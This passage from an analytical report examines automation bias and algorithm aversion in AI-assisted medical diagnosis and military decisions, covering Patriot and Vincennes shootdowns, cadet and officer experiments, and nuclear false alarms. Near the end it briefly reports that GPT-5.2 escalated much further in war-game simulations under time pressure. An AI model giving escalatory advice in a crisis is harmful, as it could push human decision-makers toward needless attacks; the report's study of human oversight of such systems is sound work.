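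The same readers coped well with false alarms. They cleared 39 per cent of the healthy X-rays that the AI had wrongly marked, compared with 21 per cent when they worked alone. Less experienced readers may not do so well. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63 to 23 per cent. The most experienced readers did not change their ratings. A military headquarters could have the same problem if its junior analysts see the alerts first and pass on only their conclusions.

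#### Faulty advice from a language model

The medical evidence most relevant to a commander who consults a language model comes from a 2025 trial with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that the researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious errors planted in them. About 70 per cent of the physicians consulted the model.

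*Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026), a notice for a talk, reports that physicians who received the faulty advice scored 14 percentage points lower than the comparison group. It describes that group as unassisted, but NEJM Clinician makes clear that the group received good advice. The harm compared with having no AI may therefore be smaller than 14 points. Physicians were still misled after twenty hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the training helped.

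A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong in three of six cases. Physicians who also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other models, scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice. The traffic light may have worked where the word "Verify" failed because it changed from case to case, while a warning attached to every instruction doesn't show people which ones to doubt.

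#### How large the effect is

A 2017 meta-analysis cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* found that wrong advice from medical software raised the likelihood of an incorrect decision by 26 per cent, much less than the mammography results would suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and no bias in four. In all four, specialists did tasks that matched their own work. Many of the findings of bias came from online workers who were judging, for example, whether a criminal would reoffend, and who had no stake in the answer and good reason to finish quickly.

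Commanders are specialists with a lot at stake, so the results from online workers probably exaggerate how readily commanders would accept bad advice. But the mammography readers were specialists too, and they still missed cancers that they had found without the AI. Commanders may also find advice harder to check than doctors do. A doctor can look at the X-ray again, whereas a commander who doubts an estimate of enemy intentions often has nothing equivalent to look at.

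### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Citing earlier research, Romeo and Conti note that higher accuracy can paradoxically make automation bias more likely because it strengthens users' trust. The table compares two systems for a hypothetical operator who reviews 20 recommendations per shift. The shares of errors that operators catch are assumptions.

| | 90% accurate | 99.9% accurate |
|---|---|---|
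| Errors in 10,000 recommendations | 1,000 | 10 |
| Average gap between errors | half a shift | 50 shifts |
| Chance of seeing no error in 100 training examples | about 1 in 38,000 | 90% |
| Share of errors that operators catch | 80% | 10% |
| Errors that operators follow | 200 | 9 |

Operators of the less accurate system see two errors a shift and learn what they look like. With the more accurate system, nine out of ten trainees finish the course without seeing an error. They may know that errors are possible, as Skitka's students did, but they have had no practice spotting them.

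Operators of the better system follow 90 per cent of its errors, compared with 20 per cent for the worse system. The better system is still far safer overall, because its operators follow 9 harmful recommendations instead of 200. In this example, deliberately using a worse system to keep people alert would do more harm than good.

The result can change if the errors fall in the cases that matter most. Suppose that ten of the 10,000 recommendations concern a possible enemy attack and that the system gets only those ten wrong. It is still 99.9 per cent accurate, and its 9,990 correct recommendations give operators good reason to trust it. This example is extreme, but a milder version is quite likely, because crises are rare and differ from the ordinary days that produced the system's record.

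Heavy reliance on a machine can be right when the machine has a good record on that specific task. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots on American aircraft carriers, who keep their hands off the controls during a catapult launch. The computer sets the angle of the aircraft more reliably than they can, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy can test this on every launch, but no armed force has a comparable record for software that recommends pre-emptive attacks.

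### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, investigated both shootdowns and a third incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. In the two shootdowns, Patriot's software had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile.

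Patriot sorts radar tracks by features such as location, speed and electronic emissions. It also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a coded radio query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The military's IFF system performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and the crews had little other information. The Defense Science Board found that a battery could be "very much alone". Its closest link was to its own battalion headquarters, and even that link was sometimes weak. An operator might have no independent way to check whether a track labelled as an incoming missile really was one.

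The public summary of the investigation does not include how long the crews had to decide. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes Army guidance from 2002, which warned that the time for engaging a ballistic missile was "very limited". The guidance made automatic engagement the default, in which the system fires by itself unless a person stops it. In some of the incidents, however, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode, which made it in effect a decision-support system, and a person accepted its recommendation to attack a wrongly identified track.

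The Defense Science Board found that the Army's Patriot operators "were trained to trust the system's software", an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. Kahn and colleagues cite criticism that the training relied on rote drills and gave little practice in judgement. They also quote a researcher who described crews as inclined towards "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War added to this trust.

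Iraq attacked less heavily than the Army had prepared for. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The units mistakenly attacked two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties, but those two made up 18 per cent of the 11 missiles and friendly aircraft they engaged. Because there were so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles in the air, a missile label deserved more doubt than the system's low error rate would suggest, and the same reasoning applies to alerts of a nuclear attack.

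The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile-defence engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles engaged caused damage or casualties. Crews who questioned every label might have spared the aircraft but let a missile through. The board nevertheless recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support them.

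### The USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down the civilian airliner Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Writers on automation often contrast the case with Patriot, because here the crew was wrong even though the machine was right. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis, the ship's combat system, identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but that the crew reported a descending military aircraft.

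The official inquiry supports only part of this. In his endorsement of the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff confirms that Aegis collected accurate data. But he also points out that Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type, which the crew had to judge for themselves. So the crew misread the altitude, but they did not overrule a correct identification by the machine.

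The *Vincennes* was already in a gun battle with Iranian boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The airliner flew towards the ship and did not answer radio warnings. Intelligence had warned of an unusual attack that weekend. After learning of the possible threat, Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire.

A sailor's console then picked up an IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, though the airliner was not transmitting it. The console received signals from a particular range, which the operator had to adjust by hand as the target moved. It was set to the area around the airfield, so the signal may have come from another aircraft there. The sailor announced an F-14, and only one officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight. This part of the accident looks much like automation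 bias, since the crew accepted the console's reading without checking which aircraft had sent the code.

The altitude error is harder to explain. Rogers received correct altitude figures until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a crew member reported that it was descending, though it was still climbing. Three others agreed, but the inquiry could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently. Rogers ordered the launch about 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports. The large shared display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and the crew had to look back and forth between screens for important data.

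The error also reached the public when Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, at first described the airliner as diving and outside its normal air corridor. The investigation found that it was climbing and inside the corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported. In his later endorsement, Crowe argued that none of the crew's mistakes was critical. His view calls for some caution, since he was defending a fellow naval officer and had repeated some of the mistakes himself. But his main argument is still worth taking seriously. He argued that even without the F-14 report, the aircraft would have kept its earlier label, "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would probably have treated it the same way, because he needed proof that it was harmless and that proof "never came".

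### Training and organisation

Patriot and Aegis can perform many of the same functions without human input, including firing. Kahn and colleagues argue that the difference lay in how the Army used Patriot and the Navy used Aegis. The Army made automatic operation the default. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track, taught them that parts of the system could fail, and held them responsible for the result.

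This contrast is useful, but two accidents cannot show which approach is safer, particularly since both services have used their systems successfully for decades. The evidence for the Navy's scepticism also includes a training manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown. The manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty, but it also required sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came, so a sailor who completely distrusted the equipment could still fire on an airliner.

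In both accidents, the procedure or the software labelled an aircraft hostile by default when it had not been shown to be harmless. Armed forces can review such defaults in peacetime, when they have time to think about how many civilian and friendly aircraft will be nearby. For software that advises on a first strike, they can likewise decide in advance what it should report when the evidence is ambiguous, and whether silence from the other side should count as a sign of attack.

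Adding people helps only if they have separate sources of information, because a second officer at the same display would probably miss the same error as the first. The pairs in Skitka's study shared one screen, and the sailors who agreed that the airliner was descending may have been repeating one another. The Patriot crews lacked good links to other radars, and the Defense Science Board wanted those links improved.

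Crews also need practice with failures. Rote drills on a system that is nearly always right teach people to accept its output quickly. Instructors can plant errors in exercises far more often than they occur in service, so that each operator has caught a few. They can also vary the errors so that operators learn to spot more than one familiar fault. This would address the lack of experience with failures behind the accuracy paradox, though Skitka's results suggest that it may be harder to train operators to notice events the system fails to flag than to reject its wrong instructions.

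## Experiments on whether soldiers and officers follow AI advice

Soldiers may treat a machine's advice differently than pilots or doctors do. In the few experiments that have tested them, soldiers were more often wary of the advice than credulous. Cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians of similar age and education. Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from software than when it came from a human officer. Both results count against the common fear that soldiers will approve whatever an AI recommends. They are weaker evidence about how soldiers would respond to advice to strike first, because the participants judged single aircraft and single targets, without the fear, fatigue and orders of a real crisis.

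### An aircraft test in nine countries

The West Point experiment reused a test designed for civilians. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten harder rounds, in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at it. They gave an answer, usually saw a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could then change their answer.

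Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, using a quiz and questions about programming, AI products and exposure to the subject. People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Someone who has used a few AI products may be impressed by them without having learned where they fail.

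This conclusion goes somewhat further than the numbers support. The study counted a changed answer the same way whether the advice was right or wrong, and the researchers decided at random which it would be. The 25 per cent must therefore include people who corrected a mistake, and the 16 per cent may partly reflect knowledgeable people who stuck with one. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly, so there were very few real experts. On average, people got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer to anyone else's.

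People who had done well in practice changed their answers less often. After AI advice, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often when the aircraft was harder to identify. When the researchers described an adviser as extensively tested, people were most willing to follow a human. They preferred the AI when the researchers described the adviser as still in testing, perhaps because they expected a partly trained machine to make fewer mistakes than a partly trained person.

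### West Point cadets and civilians

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Their main results cover AI advice in the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture.

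| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as an adjusted share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two rates for wrong advice differ mainly because they are shares of different totals. The cadets followed wrong advice 20 times, which is 3.9 per cent of all 516 rounds but about 8 per cent of the rounds in which the advice was wrong, roughly half the total. The same calculation for the civilians' 143 errors gives about 18 per cent. The published figures of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent also adjust for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and AI background, which hardly changes the result. These are the relevant figures for how often people follow AI advice when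 it is wrong.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training and exposure to AI explain the difference, though they acknowledge that their study cannot prove it. AI background did not predict errors in their statistical model, which gives some reason to doubt that knowledge of AI was the cause. The earlier survey gives another. Its fitted curve peaks at an AI background score of about 0.42, and the cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the scale. If the curve applied to them, they should have been among the easiest people to sway, but they changed their answers about half as often as the civilians.

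The cadets were better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent and were in effect guessing. The statistical model adjusts for this, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were volunteers at an American academy, and fewer than half of those invited finished the survey, which earned them a little course credit. The civilians came from nine countries, and 57 per cent were women, compared with 28 per cent of the cadets.

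The civilians had also taken the test three years earlier, in 2022, when many fewer people had used an AI than in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap does not matter much, because identifying an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology. That is true, but experience with AI could still affect how people respond to its advice, which is what the experiment measures.

#### The effect of a "tested" label

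Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The civilians changed their answers 11 to 12 per cent of the time whatever the description. It made almost no difference to the cadets whether the adviser was an AI or a human.

Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. Going by an adviser's description is a good habit if the description is true. In the experiment it was false, because the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. An officer who goes by such a label is relying on whoever wrote it to be accurate.

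The cadets were more likely than the civilians to find AI exciting and to see beneficial uses for it, but also more likely to call it dangerous. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, by about 7 percentage points, while more civilians agreed than disagreed, by about 27 points.

#### Why 44 per cent is too high for algorithm aversion

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups were far more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. This result depends on how the researchers coded the answers. They counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it, and as averse if they kept their first answer when the AI was right. Judging by the totals, those counted as averse included people whose first answer was already right and who therefore agreed with the AI.

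The cadets received correct advice in about 258 rounds, and the study counts 229 of these (89 per cent) as aversion. If the cadets had really disagreed with the advice in all 229, their first answers would have been wrong in at least 89 per cent of the rounds with correct advice, yet they were wrong in only 23 per cent of the practice rounds. Their first answers therefore almost certainly matched the advice in most of the 229 rounds.

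A rough correction is possible. Suppose the cadets were as accurate in these rounds as in practice:

- With correct advice, they would have started with the wrong answer in about 59 rounds. They changed it in 29, which leaves about 30 real rejections.
- With wrong advice, they would have started with the right answer in about 199 rounds. They gave it up in 20.

By this estimate, the cadets showed fairly good judgement, accepting about half of the corrections they needed and only a tenth of those that would have misled them. The two errors were about equally common, at 30 and 20 cases. But time limits probably made the cadets less accurate than in the practice rounds. If they were right 65 per cent of the time, there would be about 61 real rejections. The same method implies, implausibly, that the civilians accepted wrong corrections more readily than right ones, so practice scores are evidently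 an imperfect guide to the later rounds.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the adviser. They also say that the test could not measure errors of omission. Participants had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice, which may have protected them from relying on it too much. A commander who sees the machine's estimate first has no earlier judgement to defend.

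### Strike approval in the Israeli experiments

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, came closer to real targeting work by recreating the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system that armed forces use for targeting. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, which describes the project before the results were in, gives two possible outcomes. Participants might defer to the software because it seemed objective, or they might prefer human analysts because they worried about the software's limits and about who would answer for its mistakes.

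*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study that Shereshevsky conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning incidental harm to civilians and civilian property. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

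These experimental results seem to conflict with press reports that Israeli operators approved suggestions from Lavender, one of the army's targeting systems, in as little as 20 seconds. Both could be true, because participants in an experiment have no queue of further targets and no superior asking for more of them, and they know that somebody is studying their answers.

The reported comparison is also between two sources of advice, so it doesn't show whether participants decided correctly. Suppose that 60 of 100 proposed strikes are justified, and that officers approve 85 when a human proposes them and 75 when software does. They are warier of the software, but they still approve at least 15 strikes that they should have refused. Officers can therefore trust people more than machines and still trust both too much. Approving fewer of the machine's proposals is a mistake only if those proposals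 were as good as the human ones.

#### What source data changed

In the second experiment, the researchers added features meant to explain the system's recommendations. These features reduced algorithm aversion and promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the advice, according to the study's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*. A reader commented below the abstract that the display showed three points of source data for each strike. Shereshevsky describes a stronger effect than the abstract does, writing that the more detailed information eliminated the gap between human and machine advice.

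Showing officers the source data behind machine advice might raise their approval of it to match their approval of human advice without improving their decisions. The data might help them recognise sound recommendations, or it might make any recommendation look better supported. If approval rose from 70 to 80 per cent for justified strikes and from 30 to 40 per cent for unjustified ones, the gap in approval between machine and human advice could close while more people died by mistake. To find out which effect occurs, researchers would have to include some recommendations that the source data contradicts and see whether participants reject more of them when they can read the data.

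The quality of the source data also matters. In the earlier example, a dock worker's hearsay reached the commander as two matching reports. A display that only listed both reports would have made the claim look better confirmed than it was. It would have helped only if it also showed that both came from the same person.

According to the same reader, participants' attitudes also influenced their decisions. Men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. Vengefulness could matter a good deal in a crisis between states, because a commander whose side has just lost a ship may be more willing to accept a recommendation to attack, whatever its source. Recommendations from a system tested on calm officers might then meet much less resistance than its designers expected.

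### Australian cadets who ignored the labels

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI labels on a video feed would change decisions to shoot. The 81 participants were officer cadets from all the Australian services. Each played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remotely controlled weapon, and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. A stranger came into view holding either a firearm or a harmless object, such as a camera or a phone. The cadets could click a mouse to shoot, but their orders required them to identify hostile intent first. Some clips had boxes and labels like those from object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

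The labels, right or wrong, made no statistically significant difference to whether the cadets chose correctly. The clips with a phone may have been too easy for labels to help, since nearly all decisions about them were correct, but the clips with a camera were harder. For the sharper footage, the published coefficients imply that cadets chose correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger held a rifle and only about 29 per cent when the stranger held a camera. Correct labels could have prevented many of these mistaken shots, but apparently did not. With only 81 participants, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

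Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets relied on what they saw partly because the researchers had told them that the labels could be wrong. The warning alone is unlikely to explain this, because the students in Skitka's experiment received much the same warning and still followed most of the wrong instructions. Those students were also busy steering, however, and their computer aid was usually right. The Australian cadets had only one thing to watch, and the researchers had designed the labels to be wrong about as often as they were right, so anyone who compared a few of them with the picture had good reason to stop reading them.

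The aircraft test has the same weakness, since its advice was no more accurate than a coin toss. Ignoring such advice is sensible, but people might respond quite differently to a system that had been right every day for six months. These experiments therefore probably understate how often soldiers would follow a rare error from a system they had come to trust.

### What senior officers say they would trust

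*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them between 36 and 55 years old. The armed forces draw their generals and admirals from the ranks of such officers. They are therefore much closer to advising a president on a pre-emptive attack than cadets, who are a few decades away from that role. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI technology in a large war and rated how much they trusted it. The descriptions varied at random in nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, the degree of human control and the number of civilians killed.

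On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for technologies with the highest precision and 0.59 for those with the lowest. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for carrying out strikes. Going from the fewest civilian deaths to the most lowered trust by 0.31, a much larger effect than the 0.11 increase from the lowest precision to the highest. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with none, and American regulation raised it almost as much. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference, which is mild evidence against the idea that fear of falling behind makes officers less critical.

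One officer wanted accuracy above 95 per cent for strike systems that left no human to hold accountable. That standard might be sensible for software that identifies hundreds of tanks, but it would be far too low for warnings of surprise attack. Even the much more accurate alert system in the earlier example could give mostly false alarms.

The survey is only fairly loosely linked to crisis escalation and strategic decisions, though Lushenko presents it as evidence about trust in AI during both. The scenario begins with a war already under way, and the officers rate a technology after reading how many people it killed and how much it helped the mission. In a crisis, they would have to act on a recommendation before anyone knew the results. The officers also only stated how much they trusted the technology and never had to follow or reject advice. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did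 not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep that come with a crisis.

Still, as in the Israeli results, participants became warier of AI when more civilians could die. Lushenko also cites a 2019 study by Macdonald and Schneider, in which soldiers preferred piloted aircraft to drones when troops were under fire. If top leaders react the same way, they may hesitate to act on AI advice about nuclear war, where the stakes are greatest.

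### From single targets to a first strike

Neither these experiments nor the war games described earlier gave people AI advice during a simulated crisis between states. Any conclusion about escalation is therefore an extrapolation from decisions about aircraft, individual strikes and people with cameras.

Taken at face value, the West Point results suggest a lower risk than the earlier illustration of the chain of failures, which implied that people follow a quarter of bad recommendations. If people followed only 8.3 per cent of them, as the cadets did, needless escalations would fall from 1.3 to 0.4 per cent of all recommendations. At the civilians' rate of 18.2 per cent, they would fall to 0.9 per cent.

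But the cadets could check the advice by looking at the aircraft's wings. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of these error rates because one feature of the aircraft was completely hidden and nobody could verify the advice. A commander who receives an estimate of enemy intentions is in much the same position as a participant in those rounds. People in the nine-country survey changed their answers more often when the aircraft was harder to identify, so the main West Point figures may understate how easily commanders are swayed.

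High expected collateral damage, the cue that made soldiers most cautious, may also be missing. A strike on missile launchers at sea or in a desert might kill few civilians directly, so a display could accurately show low expected collateral damage. But the strike could start a war, and a collateral damage estimate normally leaves out the harm that war would cause. Officers who have learned to distrust a machine when it proposes bombing a crowded street might not distrust it when it proposes this kind of strike.

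Algorithm aversion can encourage either restraint or attack, depending on what the software advises. Participants in the Israeli study were reluctant to accept software's case for an attack, and in a crisis that reluctance could prevent an unnecessary war. But if the software in the naval confrontation correctly identified the enemy's movements as an exercise, while a trusted intelligence officer insisted that an attack was coming, a commander who preferred human advice would be more likely to strike. The aircraft test included advice in both directions, but its published error rates combine participants who mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy with those who mistook an enemy aircraft for a friendly one. Only mistaking a friendly aircraft for an enemy would lead them to fire on their own side.

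Organisations can override individuals' caution. Kahn and colleagues note that if standard procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, harm can follow even if no operator is biased. The Patriot crews of 2003 had been trained to trust their software this way. Participants in the experiments had no such order, and no superior who would ask why they had not followed the system.

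Even wary staff may approve more attacks if the software proposes many more targets. Shereshevsky considers this a more profound risk than automation bias, though on theoretical rather than experimental grounds. In Shereshevsky's example, a human-led process might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. Staff who approved only one in ten would still attack about 1,800 targets a year. An opponent would respond to the number of attacks, and might see them as an escalation even though officers had rejected most of the software's proposals.

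An experiment on escalation itself would be feasible. Officers could work through a simulated confrontation with an adviser that was right for many rounds and then made a serious mistake. Researchers would randomly vary whether the adviser was software or a staff officer, and whether the mistake favoured striking or waiting. Another group would receive no advice, to show what officers decide without it. Distinguishing an error rate of 8 per cent from one of 18 per cent would take roughly 175 officers in each group, if each faced one wrong recommendation. A war college could recruit that many, but a study limited to the few people who would actually make such a decision could not.

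## What time pressure does to human review

The soldiers in these experiments had no backlog of decisions and no incoming missile to respond to, but in service they may face either problem. A leader who receives a missile warning has one decision to make within minutes, while an officer who approves air strikes may have hundreds to make in a day. Extra staff would allow more attention to each strike, but they would not give the leader more time to decide.

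Both kinds of pressure tend to remove the slow checks from a review first, although these are the most likely to turn up information the software did not have. Suppose that reading a recommendation takes one minute, opening the reports behind it five, comparing old and new satellite images ten, and asking another agency half an hour. An officer with 20 minutes can do everything except ask the other agency, while one with 90 seconds can only read the recommendation.

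### The minutes after a missile warning

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. The table shows roughly how that time might pass if a president wanted to launch American land-based missiles before Russian warheads destroyed them. Former officials' accounts differ by several minutes, and the procedures are secret.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
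|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines |
| 2 to 5 | The warning centre judges whether the signal is real |
| 5 to 10 | Senior officers and advisers join a call, reach the president and explain the options |
| 10 to 17 | The president decides |
| 17 to 25 | The order goes out, crews check it, and the missiles leave |
| 30 | The first warheads land |

On this schedule the president has about seven minutes to decide. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, which might leave the president no time to decide.

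The deadline comes partly from policy. American submarines at sea would survive an attack on missile bases, so a president who waited for the warheads to land could still retaliate. Supporters of a fast launch reply that by then the United States would have lost its land-based missiles, and perhaps its president and the means of sending orders. A president who launches on a warning believes the war has begun and intends to retaliate, but if the warning is false, the launch is a first strike.

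#### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On the morning of 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces. At least ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board.

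Officers then checked the satellites and radars that should have detected a missile launch. None had, and within about six minutes NORAD concluded that there was no attack. Data from a simulated attack had entered the live system during software testing. The officers could discover the error because they could check the sensor readings without relying on the displays.

Early on 3 June 1980, displays at the bomber headquarters in Nebraska showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later they showed many more. Crews ran to their bombers and started the engines. But the numbers kept changing in ways that made no military sense, the Pentagon's displays did not match, and NORAD's own sensors showed nothing. The cause was a faulty chip. NORAD constantly tested its communication lines by sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles,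 and the chip had changed some of the zeros to twos. The fault returned three days later, while engineers were still looking for it, and the crews started their engines again.

The staff knew more about the system's weaknesses by then, because the November alarm had shown that the displays could present a complete attack that did not exist. They had also practised on smaller alarms. In a Senate report of October 1980, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 147 times in 18 months when officers had to assess a possible threat, nearly two a week.

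False warnings could still reach senior officials. In his memoirs, former CIA director Robert Gates describes a 3 a.m. call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. A military aide reported 220 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski knew that the president would have only three to seven minutes to decide how to respond, but asked for confirmation before waking him. The aide called back and reported 2,200 missiles. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, the aide called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Writers often date the episode to November 1979, although the hour fits the June 1980 alarm better.

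#### What Petrov knew about Oko

Stanislav Petrov had much less contrary evidence in September 1983 than the Americans had had. The Oko satellites reported one American missile and then four more, and the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Operators watching the satellites' optical images saw no rocket flame, but the launch area lay near the line between day and night, where a flame would have been hard to see. Ground radar had not confirmed an attack either, but this was weak evidence at first because real missiles would have taken several more minutes to rise above the radar's horizon.

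Petrov knew the warning system unusually well. He was an engineer who normally worked on its algorithms and only occasionally served as watch officer. He had helped write the operators' instructions, and he knew that the Soviet Union had rushed the satellites into service with unresolved faults, so he took the possibility of a malfunction seriously from the start. The five missiles the system reported also did not match what he expected of a real attack.

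Petrov could not tell from this what had gone wrong. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames. Petrov told interviewers that he had never been sure the alarm was false, and had put the odds at about even. He also said that his colleagues were career soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, and that another officer might have reported the attack as real. Nobody can know whether he was right about his colleagues, and the Soviet leadership might have waited for radar confirmation even after such a report.

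Operators would find it harder to know a machine-learning system as well as Petrov knew Oko. Engineers can describe many of a sensor's faults in a manual, but a neural network can fail on combinations of inputs nobody has thought of, and an update may replace old failures with new ones. Operators would at least need to know about the errors the system's developers had found.

#### Could software give leaders more time?

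*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways AI might have helped with such alarms. Software could compare the infrared signal of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for patterns in sensor readings that suggest a broken instrument. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software to reduce false missile tracks, using features such as an object's speed, shape and altitude. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data to identify threats.

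These are better tasks for AI than predicting an enemy's intentions. Armed forces have recorded many missile tests and space launches, so developers have real examples of what a launch looks like, and a program trained on reflections from clouds might have rejected Oko's signal. But Agahi points out that judging whether a real launch is an attack depends on political and military context that AI systems may lack. Petrov used that kind of context when he doubted that a war would begin with only five missiles.

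If software cut the warning centre's assessment from three minutes to one, the president could have nine minutes to decide instead of seven. The extra time would help only if officials kept it for the decision, and planners could instead use the faster warning to justify a faster launch.

In 1979 and 1980, people recognized the false alarms by comparing the displays with sensors that the faults had not affected. Reviewers could not make that comparison if a system combined satellite and radar readings into a single probability without also showing them separately.

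Fewer false alarms would be an improvement, but they would also change how officers reacted to the next one. Suppose better software produced one serious false alarm every ten years, and the chance of a real attack in any year was 1 in 1,000. About 99 per cent of serious alarms would still be false, but most officers would never have experienced a serious alarm and might find their first very convincing. Advice from a language model could add to the pressure, since GPT-5.2 escalated much further in Payne's war games when there was a deadline.

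### A thousand targets in 24 hours

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said its forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in one 24-hour period in 2026. The command credited AI-assisted systems for the pace, according to *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, an opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft. The piece argues that people cannot verify that many targets in a day.

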